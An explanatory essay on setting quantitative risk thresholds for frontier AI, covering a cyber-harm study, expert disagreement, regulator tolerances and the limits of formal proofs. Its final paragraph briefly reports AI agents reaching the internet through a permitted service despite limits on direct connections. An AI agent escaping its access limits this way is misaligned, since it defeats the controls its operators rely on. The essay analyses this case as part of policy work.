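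Experts estimate that criminals would succeed 2.5% of the time with a model that scores 40% on a hacking test, and 3.5% of the time with one that scores 60%. On a straight line between these points, a 3% success rate corresponds to a score of 50%, which becomes the test threshold. The threshold does not depend on how existing products score. If the best one already scores 70%, the threshold is still 50%, and the government learns that an existing product exceeds the tolerable risk.

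A developer can use the same figures to set a requirement for its safeguards. If every attacker could use a model that scores 60%, the model would add $15 million of harm. To reduce this to $10 million, the safeguards would have to prevent its use in at least a third of the attacks. Companies' frameworks have generally lacked a measurable standard like this.

The threshold fails if AI also makes attacks more common. If criminals use the model to launch 2,000 attacks a year, they would reach the 30 permitted successes at a success rate of only 1.5%, below the 2% they achieve without AI. At 2%, 40 attacks would succeed and the added harm would be $20 million, even though the criminals had become no more skilled. A hacking test could miss this, because the model might only be saving criminals time on routine work. The government would need a separate requirement, such as a limit on automated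 use.

In practice the two effects may be connected, since easier attacks could attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out this connection. A threshold calculated without it could be too high.

The government must also decide how many kinds of attack the $10 million of tolerable harm covers. If it is divided equally among nine kinds, the limit for attacks on small firms is about $1.1 million. The permitted success rate then drops to 2.1% and, if the experts' line continues downwards, the test threshold drops to about 32%. Equal shares are easy to calculate but arbitrary, as they were when British officials divided aviation's risk among 100 failure conditions.

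US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, but replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses this case to show that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer dangers. A combined limit also lets an operator with little toxic risk accept more risk from debris. The equivalent for AI would be a single limit on all cyber harm, but analysts would have to estimate far more than nine scenarios.

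### Keeping the threshold independent of existing products

People who want a particular model to pass can still influence a calculated threshold by changing the tolerance, the experts' estimates or the test. Several procedures make this harder, and regulators, companies and researchers have tried most of them in some form.

Who sets the tolerable level of harm matters most. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators should set it, because the company profits from a release while other people bear much of the risk. US nuclear regulators set safety goals themselves, and the industry's record did not affect those goals.

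But a regulator may just copy a number from elsewhere, as most seem to have done. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators did weigh costs against benefits, but they took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured benefit by companies' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

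Public panels and consultations could give the number more legitimacy. HSE itself proposed the British limits in 1988, invited public comment and published a revised version in 1992. Other officials have consulted the public without setting a figure. Members of the public asked the NRC to put numbers for acceptable risk into its new reactor rule, but it declined. The European Code drew hundreds of submissions, but each company still chooses its own limit. A panel would have more influence if it had to recommend a specific number and the regulator had to explain any departure from it.

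Fixing a threshold before anyone sees the results prevents a company from setting it just above its new model's score. This offers little protection if the company can rewrite the document that contains it alone, as xAI did after Grok 4 exceeded some of its draft thresholds. The European Code also allows later changes if the company records its reasons. The SaferAI researchers hope to register their predictions before running experiments that compare hackers working with and without AI, which would make it harder for them to reinterpret a failed prediction.

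Separating the people who set the threshold, build the model and test it has a mixed record. Boeing did not have this separation when its own employees approved parts of the 737 MAX. The Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser, but the adviser failed to challenge the safety case properly. MLCommons keeps its prompts secret from the developers it grades, but employees of some of those developers helped design the benchmark.

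The cyber study achieved only part of this separation. Murray and colleagues built the baselines, chose the benchmarks and converted the scores themselves, while outside experts reviewed or supplied estimates. They recognise that a reviewer who sees a finished figure may stay close to it. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

Experts can also estimate harm without seeing current scores. Otherwise, someone who knows that a popular product scores 60% may hesitate to say that 50% is dangerous. The cyber study partly did this by asking experts about a hypothetical model, then separately working out where real models fell on the scale, but the experts still knew roughly what current AI could do. Researchers could test how much hiding the scores helps by showing them to a randomly chosen half of the experts and comparing the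 two groups' answers.

Regulators or companies can write down in advance what would justify changing a threshold. OpenAI's framework does this for when a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but such a release is not evidence that the harm has become more tolerable.

Murray and colleagues suggest a better trigger. Analysts should review a risk model's assumptions if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures show no effect. One of their ransomware models predicts substantially more attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see, but it may be hard to tell how much of it AI caused because AI models and defences keep changing.

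### Disagreement, rare catastrophes and false precision

A threshold means little if experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. In the cyber study, the human experts considered such severe outcomes possible that the average harm exceeded at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A few pessimistic answers can therefore determine whether a model passes.

How analysts combine the answers matters too. In the hypothetical country, suppose the estimates come from two experts who disagree:

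| | Success rate at a score of 40% | Success rate at a score of 60% | Score at which success reaches 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Second expert | 3.0% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Average of their success rates | 2.6% | 3.8% | About 47% |

The analysts should average the experts' estimates of harm and calculate the threshold from the result, which gives about 47%. Averaging the experts' two thresholds instead gives 60%, but at that score the average success rate is 3.8%, which means $18 million of added harm, nearly twice what the government tolerates.

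Murray and colleagues respond to the problem of expert disagreement by arguing that published numbers let experts see exactly where they differ. This is a good reason to make the estimates, since two people who both call a risk "significant" may not realise that they disagree. It is a weaker reason to rely on the estimates before anyone has resolved the differences. Some disagreements may not affect the decision. If one expert expects $50 million of added harm and another expects $500 million, both estimates exceed a limit of $10 million.

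Rare catastrophes are harder to handle because they have no useful base rate. After fifty years without a certain kind of biological attack, we could conclude from the rule of three only that its yearly probability is probably below 6%. If the tolerable probability is 1 in 10,000, that bound is 600 times too high. For an entirely new kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any improvement from AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk where extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling these outcomes separately.

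Regulators can set stricter limits for larger disasters. The Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident is 1 in 100,000 for one that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, which reflects a greater aversion to catastrophe. But someone still has to estimate the probability before applying the limit. When that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 600, a cautious capability threshold with several layers of safeguards is a better basis for decisions.

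Precise numbers can also hide how little anyone knows. A test threshold of 50% looks like a measurement, even if it depends on two guesses and a straight line between them. The GovAI researchers worry that companies could use the uncertainty to get the estimates they want, and that the calculation would make those estimates look more credible.

Thresholds set without numbers would still rest on guesses. The European Code allows a provider to call a risk "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 to one reader and 1 in 1,000 to another. A vague prediction is also hard to prove wrong, so its makers learn less from experience. It is better to publish the range and use it. In the example, a score of 40% could trigger further tests and outside review, because at least one expert thinks the limit lies there. A score of about 47% could require stronger safeguards unless the regulator accepted written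 reasons for waiting.

### What a formal proof would add

Testing cannot show that a system will never do something, but for some systems a mathematical proof can. Engineers write a formal specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and prove that the system satisfies it in every situation covered by their assumptions. For an insulin pump, they might prove that the software never orders more than a set dose in an hour, whatever the sensor reading.

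Doctors have to choose the dose limit from evidence about patients, because the proof does not determine what it should be. They could choose badly or copy the limit from the best-selling pump, and the engineers could then prove that the pump obeys a dangerous limit. The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware, such as that the pump delivers the dose the software specifies.

Even writing the specification for a general-purpose AI model is difficult, because nobody has an exact definition of "help with a cyberattack" that covers every request and context. The software around the model is easier to specify, but engineers can still leave something out. Suppose OpenAI had proved before July 2026 that its agents could connect directly only to approved services. Even with a correct proof, the agents could still have reached the internet, because they got out through a service they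 were allowed to use.
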